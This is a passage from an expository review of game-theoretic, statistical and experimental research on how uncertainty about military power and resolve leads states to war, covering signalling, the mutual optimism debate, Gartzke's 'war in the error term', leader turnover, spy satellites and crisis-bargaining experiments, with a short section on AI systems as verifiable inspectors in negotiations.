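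Governments can also create uncertainty about their strength where none existed. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that begin with no private information and decide how much to invest in their armies before they bargain. Each chooses to keep the other uncertain about the exact size of its forces, even though this creates a risk of war.

Suppose state B can't see state A's army but is certain that A has bought an expensive one, and makes concessions because of it. A could then get the same concessions without buying the army, so B shouldn't be certain. But if B were certain that A had no army, it would concede little, and A would have a reason to buy one. A is therefore likely to remain somewhat unpredictable. Lindsey notes that the states in Meirowitz and Sartori's model would keep the peace if they could fully reveal their capabilities,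 so this result also depends on capabilities being hard to prove.

### Costly signals of resolve

A resolved B can't show A its resolve directly, but it can send a costly signal, an act that a less resolved or weaker side would be unwilling to imitate. Slantchev explains that the act must be so costly or risky that an unresolved B wouldn't gain from it even if it convinced A that B was resolved. Researchers distinguish sunk costs, which B bears whatever happens next, from tied hands, which impose costs on B only if it later backs down.

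A large naval exercise is an example of a sunk cost. Suppose A would hand over a disputed island if it thought B cared enough about it. The island is worth $10 billion to a determined B and $2 billion to a half-hearted one. An exercise costing $3 billion would be worthwhile only for the determined B, so A could infer from the exercise that B valued the island at more than $3 billion.

The exercise could show how much B values the island, but not how B feels about casualties. If the island is worth $10 billion to every type of B, and the types differ only in how much they mind casualties, any of them would gladly spend $3 billion to get it without fighting. The money is also gone by the time B has to decide whether to fight, so having spent it gives B no more reason to fight.

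A leader ties his hands when he publicly promises to fight, since voters may punish him for breaking his word. Suppose B has a 0.4 chance of winning the $10 billion island, but a war would cost it $6 billion. War is then worth −$2 billion to B, so it would normally back down if A stood firm. After making the promise, B's leader would fight only if breaking it would cost him the equivalent of more than $2 billion.

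With the larger penalty, A can be confident that B will fight, but can't infer that B was willing to fight before the promise. Even this reluctant leader might make the promise if he expected A to give way. If A would give way nine times out of ten, the promise would be worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = $8.8 billion to him. The promise's effect on his later choice matters for forecasting. To interpret the promise, A also has to know how severely B's voters would punish him for breaking it, which may be no easier to judge than B's resolve.

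Tying its hands is dangerous for B if A has also committed itself or was always prepared to fight. States can tie their hands with troops as well as promises. Slantchev describes how a state may commit so much of its army that it won't back down, but too little to make its opponent back down. Unlike speeches, sending troops also improves B's chance of winning. In earlier work, Slantchev found that this can allow a strong side to get better terms without a higher risk of war, because the expense deters bluffers and the additional troops make war less attractive to the opponent.

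Some signals can work even if sending them carries no penalty. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager models states bargaining over two issues at once. In a dispute over one issue, every type of B wants A to think it is resolved, so its words reveal little. With two issues, a threat over one can be informative, particularly if A is known to care a lot about that issue. This is probably because a B that cared more about the other issue would lose something by threatening over this one. Trager finds that states can sometimes even make it certain that they will fight unless they get their way on both. Diplomats therefore have more ways to communicate resolve than in a single-issue model, but a rival still has to infer it from which threats they choose to make.

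### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

A might also learn about B's strength from B's decision to fight. This possibility has led to a long dispute over Blainey's idea that mutual optimism causes war.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism wouldn't lead rational states to fight if both had to agree to war. They illustrate this with a bet between Alice and Bob, who each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

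Alice should not play with a 4, even though it beats a typical roll. Bob would never play with a 3 or less, so if he is willing to play, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so he should not play with a 5, which can at best tie against those numbers. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so neither ever plays. Similarly, if an enemy is willing to fight, a government should suspect that it has underestimated the enemy or overestimated itself.

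The argument requires that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can choose a peaceful settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay made these assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and didn't claim that every crisis satisfies them.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that the assumptions let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. A state that prefers war to the terms on offer can start one. Their model, like the earlier example of hidden power, has a single offer, and only B knows its strength. In that example, A makes a low offer if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 0.5, and a strong B then fights. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough that B is weak to make the low offer, and B optimistic when it is strong. By these definitions,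 war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) that this uses "optimistic" in two senses: B is optimistic about winning a war, while A is optimistic that B will accept its offer. They also argued that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information, and that in bargaining it should mean the two sides' expected gains from war add up to more than the whole stake.

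In the hidden-power example, a war with a strong B involves mutual optimism by Slantchev and Tarar's definition, but not by Fey and Ramsay's. If A thinks there is a 0.4 chance that B is strong, its own average chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, and war is worth 0.55 to it. War is worth 0.35 to a strong B. These values add up to 0.90, so both sides would prefer some divisions of the stake to war, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A still makes the low offer because risking war gives it a better result on average.

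In their later work on uncertainty about victory, Fey and Ramsay let either side start a war and give both sides private information. Suppose two countries can each either keep half of the stake or attack. Each is equally likely to have a new weapon such as poison gas, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither. A country with the weapon beats a country with neither 90% of the time, but beats one with only the defence 30% of the time. In any other war, each side wins half the time.

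A country with the weapon and a country with the defence would both win about 57% of the time on average, so both expect to gain from war if its losses are small enough. But the defence is an advantage only against a country with the weapon, and that country will attack anyway. A country with the defence can therefore decide as if its rival didn't have the weapon, which gives it even odds and no reason to attack. As a result, two countries with defences stay at peace even though both are optimistic, while a country with the weapon attacks one with neither weapon nor defence, even though the victim was never optimistic.

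Fey and Ramsay give another example in which every type of each country expects to do worse in war than by keeping half the stake. One equilibrium is peaceful, but war can start in another, where only vulnerable countries hold back. In that case, a country that isn't vulnerable treats its rival's restraint as a sign of weakness and attacks.

The dispute is partly about words, but Fey and Ramsay have the better argument on whether war requires both sides to be optimistic about winning. It does not, because one confident government can start a war if nothing stops it from attacking. Slantchev and Tarar are right that private information about strength can still lead rational states to fight, and Fey and Ramsay don't deny this.

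A feint also makes it harder to learn from an enemy's willingness to fight. Slantchev notes that if A has misled B into feeling strong, A will attribute B's confidence to the deception and won't lower its estimate of its own chances because of it.

Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism in terms of power, but resolve can have a similar effect when the outcome depends on who gives up first.

### A strong side and a determined one

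Wars often start between countries that everyone knows are unequal in power. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by one widely used index, and most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) argues that both sides in such a war could believe they had a path to victory because each may be hopeful about a different weakness in its enemy.

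In the model, a strong A and a weak B bargain twice, each time over a new stake worth 1. Each side is uncertain about the other's capabilities and resolve. A makes an offer, and B can accept it or fight. Fighting may end in outright victory, which gives the winner the stake in both periods. If it doesn't, A makes a new offer in the second period.

In one equilibrium, A begins with a harsh offer that B accepts only if it has both low capabilities and low resolve. A hopes that B lacks the capabilities to survive the first battle, since a quick victory would spare A from making concessions later. B hopes to survive that battle and then find that A lacks the resolve to continue. If B survives, A makes a generous offer if its own resolve is low and a harsher one if its resolve is high.

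B learns nothing about A's resolve from the opening offer, because A makes the same offer whether its resolve is high or low. B may therefore keep hoping that A will tire, even though B knows that A is stronger. This equilibrium exists only if the weak side's prospects in war depend more on capabilities than on resolve, and the strong side's depend more on resolve.

Reed argued that uncertainty about power is greatest when the two sides are nearly equal. Debs shows how rivals can make incompatible forecasts even when everyone agrees which is stronger, because the weak side's ability to survive and the strong side's patience may still be unknown. He applies this logic to the Pacific War of 1941–1945, when Japan faced a much stronger United States. The case makes the argument plausible, but one war is not enough to establish how often it applies.

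### Clearer knowledge of one's own stakes

A government may not know how much winning would be worth to it, though most models in this field assume it does. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) drop that assumption and ask what happens if both sides become better at judging their own stakes.

In one model, a confrontation escalates until one side concedes or disaster strikes. Each side has a private estimate of what it would gain by prevailing and decides how far to go before conceding. Neither knows when disaster will strike. If one side concedes in time, it gets a payoff of 1 and its opponent gets 1 plus the value of prevailing. If disaster strikes first, both get nothing.

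A government that knows little about its own stake in a dispute may always estimate it to be about average. As it learns more, it will sometimes find that the stake is worth very little to it and sometimes that it is worth a great deal, so its estimates vary more, but their average stays the same. Sorokin and Winter prove that when the two sides start out alike and both learn more about their own stakes in this way, peace becomes more likely and both are better off on average.

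Their equilibrium formula gives the following probabilities if the estimates are spread evenly over each range.

| Situation | Range of each side's estimated gain from prevailing | Average | Chance that someone concedes before disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague self-knowledge | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | 68% |
| Clear self-knowledge | 0 to 2 | 1 | 79% |
| Clear self-knowledge, higher stakes | 1 to 3 | 2 | 58% |

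A government concedes earlier if it learns its stake is small and holds out longer if it learns its stake is large. The early concessions have more effect because a single concession ends the confrontation. Higher stakes make both sides hold out longer, which increases the danger of disaster.

If the two sides start out alike and only one learns slightly more, peace still becomes more likely, but the effect is about half as large. If they start out different, even a small improvement in what one side knows can make peace less likely. So an adviser who helps only one government understand its interests can't assume this will reduce the risk of war.

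In this model, information promotes peace even though neither side reveals anything to the other. But the sides can't make offers or divide the stake, and one side's information has no bearing on what the other would gain by winning. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about cases where it does (interdependent values), so the result doesn't extend to better knowledge of military strength.

### Disclosure between AI systems

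Advanced AI systems might be able to reveal military secrets to each other under a binding promise not to exploit them. Before seeing system B's secret, system A would commit to giving B a better settlement if the secret proved genuine. A would also commit to fighting as if it had never seen the secret if the two still failed to agree.

In the example based on Lindsey's model, if B were certain of achieving surprise, it would get 0.7 from war and A would get 0.1. Both would do better than by fighting if A promised B 0.8 of the stake in return for proof of B's plan. Human governments would find it hard to make this promise credible, because generals who had seen the plan could hardly ignore it in a war. A could instead send a copy of an AI system that would examine the plan, report only whether it was genuine, and delete itself.

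When war would do little damage, peace cannot be guaranteed because a weak B can claim to be strong. Such inspections would remove this obstacle if they worked. In the earlier example of such a war, a strong B that could safely prove its strength could reach a settlement with A. A could infer that a B that offered no proof was weak, and settle with it on different terms.

It is hard for A to show that it will keep its promise. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) discusses conditional commitments, in which each agent's commitment depends on what the others have committed to do. It notes that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or, in the version by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), their models' source code, which may be impractical. A military AI system's code could contain the secrets its owner wants to protect.

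The two sides could build a separate inspector that held neither side's secrets, but each would have to make sure the other hadn't tampered with it. Even full access to a system's code and internal parameters may not be enough to predict how it will behave. B also reveals to A that it has something worth hiding just by asking for an inspection.

Imperfect verification could be enough. If A broke its promise and prepared for B's attack, war would be worth only 0.4 to B. But as long as the chance of betrayal was below 25%, B would still do better on average by disclosing its plan in return for a promised 0.8 than by fighting for 0.7. If B were less certain of surprise, it would have less to lose from disclosure and could accept a greater risk of betrayal.

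A promise of this kind does much less to encourage B to reveal its resolve. A can use knowledge of B's weapons both to set the terms of a deal and to prepare for battle, and it can promise to use that knowledge only for the deal. But if resolve doesn't affect the odds of winning, A would mainly use knowledge of B's resolve to decide how little to offer. A soft B would gain from disclosure only if A promised to ignore what it learned, and then A would have no reason to ask. A tough B would usually be happy for A to know how tough it is, so it needs a way to prove its resolve more than it needs protection.

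An AI inspector might supply that proof if B had let another AI system decide whether to fight. The inspector could test how much loss that system would accept before ordering a surrender, although the proof would hold only while nobody could change or overrule the system. If a human leader makes the decision, an inspector could examine his orders, private messages and casualty estimates. These might show what he intended when he wrote them, unless he wrote them with the inspection in mind. But the inspector can't discover how many deaths he would accept if he hasn't yet decided.

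## What statistical studies of disputes and wars can show

To compare uncertainty about power with uncertainty about resolve across many disputes, a researcher needs a measure of each. Power is easier to measure because outsiders can count soldiers, tanks and budgets. A widely used index from the Correlates of War project combines demographic, economic and military figures into an estimate of each country's share of the world's capabilities.

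Even military spending is hard to measure. China's official defence budget for 2024 was $232 billion, but some analysts put its real spending at about $700 billion. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) attributes the highest figures to unbalanced accounting for spending outside the official budget and flawed adjustments for Chinese prices, and estimates the total at $471 billion. A researcher who knew the exact amount would still have to work out what it implied about China's chance of winning a particular war.

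Resolve is much harder to measure than military power. Researchers often infer it from a government's behaviour, and then cannot use it to explain that behaviour. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, warned that researchers are most tempted to make this inference after a war has happened.

The models also concern what one side doesn't know about the other, so measuring power or resolve alone is not enough. Most studies use a stand-in for this uncertainty, some circumstance that should make a country's power or resolve harder or easier to judge. One stand-in for uncertainty about power is parity, because Reed argued that countries of nearly equal power are the most unsure of each other's strength. But Bas and Schub, in a study described in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), argued that estimates of uncertainty about a war's outcome should account for third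 parties who might join in. They argued that greater uncertainty about the outcome makes conflict less likely.

Military parity is a doubtful measure of private information. If both sides know that a war would be an even contest, its outcome is as unpredictable as it can be, yet neither side is wrong about the odds. Cautious leaders might well prefer a settlement to such a gamble.

### Gartzke's coin toss

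Gartzke argued that theory itself limits how well anyone can predict war. If both governments know a fact that affects their prospects, such as a large advantage in tanks, they can allow for it in the terms of a settlement. Facts they don't know can't influence their demands. On this argument, a mistake that nobody could foresee must be the difference between a crisis that ends in war and one that ends in a deal. Gartzke therefore placed war in the error term, the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables fail to explain.

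Gartzke's proof uses two states, A and B, that dispute $100 and have an even chance of winning it in a war. War would cost A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which in one version is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. Gartzke reasoned that A's best demand is $75, the most that the average B would accept. Half of the possible types of B would rather fight than accept that demand, so war would be as hard to predict as a coin toss.

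But A can do better by demanding less. War is worth $30 to A, so a demand of $75 brings it an average of 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = $52.50. A demand of $65 brings 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = $54.50, the highest average A can get, and lowers the chance of war to 30%. If war cost A $40, its best demand would be $55 and the chance of war would be 10%. The chance of war is 50%, as in a coin toss, only if war costs A nothing.

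Gartzke's argument is therefore too strong as stated. Both sides know how much war would hurt A, and this still affects how often war happens, because A takes fewer risks when the harm would be greater. A forecaster could use that, but neither A nor the forecaster can tell whether a particular B is one of the types that will refuse.

Even this weaker conclusion assumes that governments are rational and that their beliefs about each other are right on average. If leaders regularly overrate their own armies, an outsider who knows this can foresee wars that the leaders don't. Gartzke quotes Fearon's remark that academics could out-predict leaders only if leaders had significant cognitive biases. The conclusion also assumes that the outsider lacks B's private information, since anyone who had it could predict B's answer.

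Gartzke also set commitment problems aside. He argued that if some arrangement eventually ends a war over a shift in power, governments that foresaw it could adopt it without fighting. If only exhaustion could end the war, the prospect should frighten them into a deal. This argument seems hasty, because a decisive victory can remove a rising rival altogether, and the rival would never agree to that in a treaty. Gartzke himself noted that commitment problems seem more prominent in civil wars, and Powell pointed out that many civil wars last for years.

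Finally, the argument is about which crises become wars, which is much harder to predict than peace. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data set, which covers threats and displays of force as well as fighting, lists 2,332 incidents from 1816 to 2001, or between 12 and 13 a year. A world of 190 countries has almost 18,000 pairs. A yearly forecast that a given pair would have no dispute would therefore nearly always be right, and a factor that doubled the pair's risk might still leave that risk well below 1%.

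Researchers can test whether war is more common where uncertainty is greater. Gartzke accepted this, and expected that states would fight less often if they could communicate their resolve credibly. He thought such tests needed large samples that include crises that did not lead to war. A case study of a single war can't show whether the same conditions usually end in peace.

### Secret allies and spy satellites

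A secret alliance is an almost pure case of hidden power. A rival that doesn't know about the ally overrates its own chance of winning, and may make an offer that it considers generous but that is too low to prevent war.

Bas and Schub studied secret alliances in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects, and concluded that mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict. The finding doesn't depend on the conclusion, because hidden strength on one side can cause a war without mutual optimism in Fey and Ramsay's sense.

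This research isolates uncertainty about power better than a comparison of equal and unequal rivals does. But a government may look for a secret ally because it already expects a war, so the alliance may not have caused the fighting. An ally also helps B only if it joins the fighting, so from A's point of view the ally's resolve is part of B's power. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that leaders base their choices partly on how they expect third parties to respond, and that rivals can form inconsistent estimates of their relative capabilities and resolve.

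Reconnaissance satellites should have the opposite effect to secret alliances, because they make armies harder to hide. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 and found that disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or its target had such satellites, especially if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they reported that countries with satellites were less likely to face attack even after allowing for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

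In the study's explanation, satellites improve a state's knowledge of an enemy's strength and also make surprise attacks harder, which removes the advantage that B gained from secrecy in Lindsey's model. The study therefore provides more evidence about power than about resolve, but it doesn't separate the effect of A's improved knowledge from that of B's reduced chance of success. Satellite owners tend to be rich and well armed, some with nuclear weapons, and a general measure of capabilities may not capture every reason that others leave them alone.

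In theory, more information can turn peace into war. In Fey and Ramsay's model, this can happen when one of two optimistic countries becomes fully informed and only the other remains optimistic. Early and Gartzke nevertheless found fewer serious disputes even where only one side had satellites.

Satellites provide limited information about resolve. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that Russia could no longer hide its build-up but that observers could not use satellites to answer "why" questions. They suggested that Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise, but he invaded anyway. One war can't overturn a statistical tendency, but in this case many people misjudged Russia's intention even though everyone could see the troops.

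### New leaders

Researchers can look for uncertainty about resolve when a country changes leaders, because its army usually stays much the same. Game Theory 101's *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure* suggests using time in office as a stand-in for uncertainty, since opponents have had less time to gather intelligence on a new leader.

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) presents a formal model in which successive leaders of the same state may differ in resolve, their resolve is private information, and how they bargain and fight affects how long they stay in power. A new leader has a reason to act tough early, to build a reputation that will help in later disputes, but a rival also has a reason to press the new leader for concessions in case he lacks resolve. Amanda Licht, who later worked with Wolford, told Binghamton University that this is a trap because both leaders would rather avoid the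 conflict that results.

In *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, Wu and Wolford (2018) found that militarized disputes are most likely to escalate to the use of force soon after a change of leader or of political institutions, and become less likely to do so with time, provided that the two countries can expect further disputes. Their method avoids a problem in earlier research. Leaders who would suffer badly for backing down tend to stay out of disputes in which they might have to, so records of past disputes contain few examples of leaders suffering for it.

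In *Same as the Old Boss?* (2021), Wu, Licht and Wolford studied strategic rivals between 1918 and 2007 and found that escalation became less likely over a leader's time in office only after some kinds of turnover. The risk under a new leader depends on how he came to power and on the country's political system, because these affect how much rivals already know about him and whether they expect to deal with him again.

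We would expect this decline over time if rivals were gradually learning a leader's resolve, and there is no obvious reason for military power to follow the same pattern. These studies therefore separate resolve from power fairly well, but they are less successful at separating uncertainty about resolve from a real change in it. A new leader may be more hawkish than the last. Leaders who fight early and lose may also lose office, so that those who remain were more cautious all along.

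Recent work also casts doubt on using a change of leader to measure uncertainty. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which draws on evidence from ancient China, attributes the effect of turnover to the domestic constraints that new leaders face, however strong they are. If so, a rival may attack during a succession because it sees an opportunity, even if it has no doubt about anyone's resolve. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) tested whether the uncertainty that comes with a new leader leads a country to order fewer weapons from its previous suppliers. He found no support for this in data on pairs of countries around the world, using several ways of measuring the variables. Arms sales are very different from crises, so this doesn't refute Wu and Wolford, but it suggests that a change of leader is not a reliable measure of uncertainty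 in general.

### Past retreats and victories

If rivals infer resolve from past conduct, a country that backs down should face more challenges afterwards. Records of disputes from 1816 to 2001 show this pattern. The comparison is based on whether one country in each pair started a dispute with the other in each year. A country gets a bad record if it yields without using force, and the weight given to that record falls by a tenth each year until it reaches zero.

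| Past conduct | Compared with | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded without force last year | No such retreat in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers that were not the earlier opponent | No such retreat in ten years | About 60% higher |
| Yielded in a territorial dispute last year | No such retreat in ten years | More than 15 times as high for a new territorial dispute |
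| Fought and won last year | No such victory in ten years | About a third lower |

The figure in the first row accounts for some countries getting into more disputes of every kind, which gives them more chances both to yield and to face a challenge. Without that adjustment, it is more than two and a half times. The association also remains when each pair of countries is compared only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as an exposed border.

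It is less certain whether these are reputations for resolve. Yielding may show that a government cares little about the stake, but it may also show that its army is weak. A victory shows both strength and a willingness to fight, so it doesn't separate uncertainty about power from uncertainty about resolve either. The territorial result at least suggests that rivals learn mainly about particular stakes, because yielding over other issues had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial disputes.

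A bad record also seems to outlast the leader who earned it. The added risk of being challenged was statistically indistinguishable whether or not that leader was still in power. This is in tension with the idea that rivals have to judge each new leader afresh. But the finding about records concerns who gets challenged, while the finding about new leaders concerns whether a dispute escalates to force. A rival may use a country's record to choose whom to threaten and then test the new leader's resolve once the dispute has begun.

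Gartzke's argument predicts more challenges to a country that has backed down, but not necessarily more wars, because everyone can see that it backed down and rivals should demand more of it. Rivals can still misjudge a particular case badly, as when Argentina's foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for the Falklands.

### Attempts to measure uncertainty itself

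Satellites and new leaders are only proxies for uncertainty, so it would be more direct to study how accurately governments judge each other. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) ask which factors affect the validity of assessments of military capabilities, and when uncertainty about those capabilities should be especially high or low. Their question is deliberately limited to power, but it matters for the whole field because any study that uses parity or technology as a proxy for uncertainty assumes an answer to it.

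Alam, in *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, says that scholars have yet to quantify uncertainty and proposes a statistical model to estimate it from conflicts themselves. The model has two underlying processes, one of which produces information problems. Researchers can observe whether a conflict started but not each process separately, so they have to use the model to infer the processes.

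Similar observations can have different explanations. Suppose two pairs of rivals each have a 4% chance of conflict in a given year. In one pair, serious misunderstandings arise in 40% of years and lead to conflict in 10% of those cases. In the other, they arise in 10% of years and lead to conflict in 40% of those cases. A count of conflicts alone can't distinguish the two, so the researcher has to decide in advance which variables affect misunderstandings and which affect whether they lead to conflict. The researcher would need further assumptions of this kind to separate doubts about power from doubts about resolve.

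### What battles and refused offers reveal

Once a war has begun, battles give each side new evidence about strength, and refused offers may give evidence about either strength or resolve. The earlier one-offer example can illustrate this if the war is a series of battles with offers in between. A again starts out believing there is a 60% chance that B is tough.

Suppose B's toughness comes from power, and A wins each battle with probability 0.75 against a weak B and 0.5 against a strong one. A is twice as likely to lose to a strong B, so losing one battle raises its estimate that B is strong from 60% to 75%. If B's toughness comes from resolve instead, A has a 0.6 chance of winning each battle against either type, so it learns nothing from the result about which type it faces.

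Now suppose a tough B always refuses a poor offer, while a soft B refuses half the time in the hope of a better one. A tough B is again twice as likely to refuse, whatever makes it tough.

| What A has seen | Chance that B is tough, if toughness comes from power | Chance that B is tough, if toughness comes from resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 60% |
| A loses a battle | 75% | 60% |
| A wins a battle | 50% | 60% |
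| B refuses a poor offer | 75% | 75% |
| A wins two battles, then B refuses a poor offer | 57% | 75% |

An opponent that keeps refusing poor terms while it loses battles is more likely to be determined than militarily strong. The other side might learn this only after a good deal of fighting, because it needs to see both the refusals and the battle results to tell the difference.

A refusal is informative only if it costs B something. In Gartzke's example, a B that had to fight at once would refuse a demand of $65 only if its cost of war was below $15. If A could make a second demand before any fighting, it would take a refusal as a sign of low costs and ask for just $50. But then a B with a cost of $30 would also refuse the first demand, to get the lower one. A battle between offers makes this bluff costly, which helps A distinguish a determined B from a bluffing one. Gartzke therefore describes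 war itself as a signal.

Casualties are weaker evidence of resolve than they appear, because the losses a government will accept also depend on how likely it thinks it is to win. Fighting on after 20,000 deaths also does not show that a government would have accepted that many at the start, since it may have expected a short war.

The length of a war is also hard to interpret. Uncertainty about strength should fade as battles accumulate, so a war that continues after many one-sided battles suggests uncertainty about resolve or a commitment problem. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know who won the battles and what each side offered and when, but governments often keep their offers secret. Fighting can also change the strength or resolve that each side is trying to gauge, by destroying an army or hardening public opinion.

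## How people judge resolve in controlled experiments

Records of real crises rarely show what one government believed about another, let alone whether the belief was right. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants what they believe. They can also change a country's power while holding its resolve constant, which seldom happens in real crises.

Most of this research uses one of two designs. In a survey experiment, participants read about a dispute and judge how likely a country is to stand firm. If the country is imaginary, it has no true resolve, so the answers show only what makes a country look resolved. In a bargaining game played for money, a computer gives each player a private payoff from fighting. The researcher knows this payoff and can measure how far the opponent's guess is from it.

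### What makes a country look resolved

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) ran a conjoint experiment. In this design, participants judge descriptions that combine several features, each drawn at random. Suppose the features include the strength of a country's army and the size of its stake in the dispute. Countries with strong armies then have large stakes about as often as countries with weak armies. If participants judge the countries with strong armies to be more resolved, army strength must be the reason.

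Ordinary Americans relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions to judge resolve. Stakes are part of resolve by definition in the bargaining model, and past actions are a sensible guide if resolve is a lasting trait. Using capabilities is harder to justify, because power and resolve are separate in the model.

Judging resolve by military power makes some sense, because a stronger army may lose fewer soldiers and a government that expects to win will accept heavier losses. Someone who only wants to know whether a country will stand firm should therefore consider its army. But a government deciding what to offer its rival has already counted the rival's army in its estimate of who would win, so using it again to judge resolve would count it twice.

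Suppose A thinks B has a 0.4 chance of winning and a cost of war of 0.15, so B would accept as little as 0.25 of the stake. A then learns that B has bought new tanks, which raise B's chance to 0.5 and its minimum acceptable share to 0.35. If A also takes the tanks as a sign of determination and lowers its estimate of B's cost to 0.05, it will think B needs 0.45. A would concede more than it had to, but there would be no war.

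The same habit is more dangerous when the opponent is weak. Suppose B has only a 0.3 chance of winning but minds losses very little, with a cost of 0.05, so it will fight if offered less than 0.25. If A assumes that a weak country also lacks resolve and puts B's cost at 0.20, it will offer 0.10 and expect B to accept, but B will fight. The experiment shows that people use power as a cue to resolve, which would lead them to count power twice in this way. It can't show whether they do, because judging resolve is only one part of choosing an offer.

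Kertzer and colleagues also found that people see democracies as less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers shared the American public's view. An influential theory predicts the opposite, on the grounds that voters make it hard for a democratic leader to back down from a public threat.

Democratic leaders might be bound by their threats even if nobody thinks so. In the earlier example of a disputed island, a reluctant leader gained $8.8 billion on average from a promise to fight, because his rival would give way nine times out of ten. If voters would still hold him to the promise, but the rival doubts this and gives way only one time in ten, the promise usually leads to the war he had hoped to avoid and loses him $0.8 billion on average (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2).

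### A crisis game played for money

In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) paid 96 university students to play a short crisis game against one another. Player 1 can challenge player 2 or leave things as they are. If player 1 challenges, player 2 can give in or resist. If player 2 resists, player 1 can back down or fight.

| How the round ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
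|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 gives in | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Player 1 backs down | −0.1 or −0.3 | 0.5 |
| The players fight | 0.5 plus own private value | 0.5 plus own private value |

The private values average zero, and half of them fall between −1.1 and 1.1. Each student knew the rules, the payoffs and how the values were distributed, but not the opponent's value. Before starting, the students had to answer questions about the game correctly. Each played about 60 rounds, with a new opponent, role and private value every time.

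Tingley and Wang sometimes describe a low private value as weakness, but here it counts as low resolve because it does not affect what the opponent gets from a fight.

The penalty for backing down was 0.1 in half the sessions and 0.3 in the other half. This penalty is a simple form of tying hands, and its size determines whether bluffing is worthwhile. With the small penalty, player 2 should give in 23% of the time in equilibrium. A player 1 who bluffs and plans to back down if player 2 resists would earn 0.23 × 0.5 − 0.77 × 0.1, an average gain of about 0.04, so every player 1 should make the challenge. With the large penalty, player 2 should give in 31% of the time, and the bluffer would earn 0.31 × 0.5 − 0.69 × 0.3, an average loss of about 0.05, so only those willing to fight should make the challenge.

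Tingley and Wang's supplementary material (2010) reports how often the students made each move. The last row below multiplies the three rates above it.

| | Small penalty, equilibrium | Small penalty, students | Large penalty, equilibrium | Large penalty, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 makes a challenge | 100% | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Player 2 resists a challenge | 77% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
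| Player 1 fights if resisted | 65% | 83% | 100% | 91% |
| Rounds that end in a fight | 50% | 48% | 46% | 45% |

The share of rounds that ended in a fight was very close to the prediction, but with the small penalty this was because two departures from the theory nearly cancelled out. Fewer students made a challenge than predicted, and those who did were more likely to go through with it, which means students bluffed less than the theory predicts. The average gain from bluffing was so small that a student who disliked risk could reasonably have chosen not to bluff.

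The amount of fighting is weak evidence about real crises, because fighting in this game does no damage on average. Two players with average private values together earn 1 point from a fight and at most 0.4 from any other ending, but in the bargaining model war always leaves the two sides with less to share. The comparison between the two penalties is more useful, since it depends only on how the students responded to a change in the rules.

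### Guessing the opponent's private value

After each move, the student who had watched it guessed the opponent's private value. Each guess earned 0.5 points minus a tenth of the squared error. Before anyone moved, the best guess was zero.

| What the student saw | Penalty for backing down | Equilibrium belief | True average | Students' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A challenge | Small | 0 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
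| A challenge | Large | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| No challenge | Small | None | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| No challenge | Large | −1.93 | −1.87 | −1.44 |
| Resistance | Small | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Resistance | Large | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| No resistance | Small | −2.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |
| No resistance | Large | −2.00 | −1.88 | −1.36 |

(The equilibrium gives no belief for "no challenge" with the small penalty, because that should never happen.)

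The students understood that a challenge means more when the penalty for backing down is large. Their average guess after a challenge was 0.77 with the large penalty and 0.58 with the small one, a statistically significant difference. People can therefore follow the logic of tied hands when the experimenter tells them the exact penalty. This suggests that the low opinion of democratic resolve in the survey experiment doesn't come from failing to understand that logic. It may come from doubt that voters punish leaders who back down.

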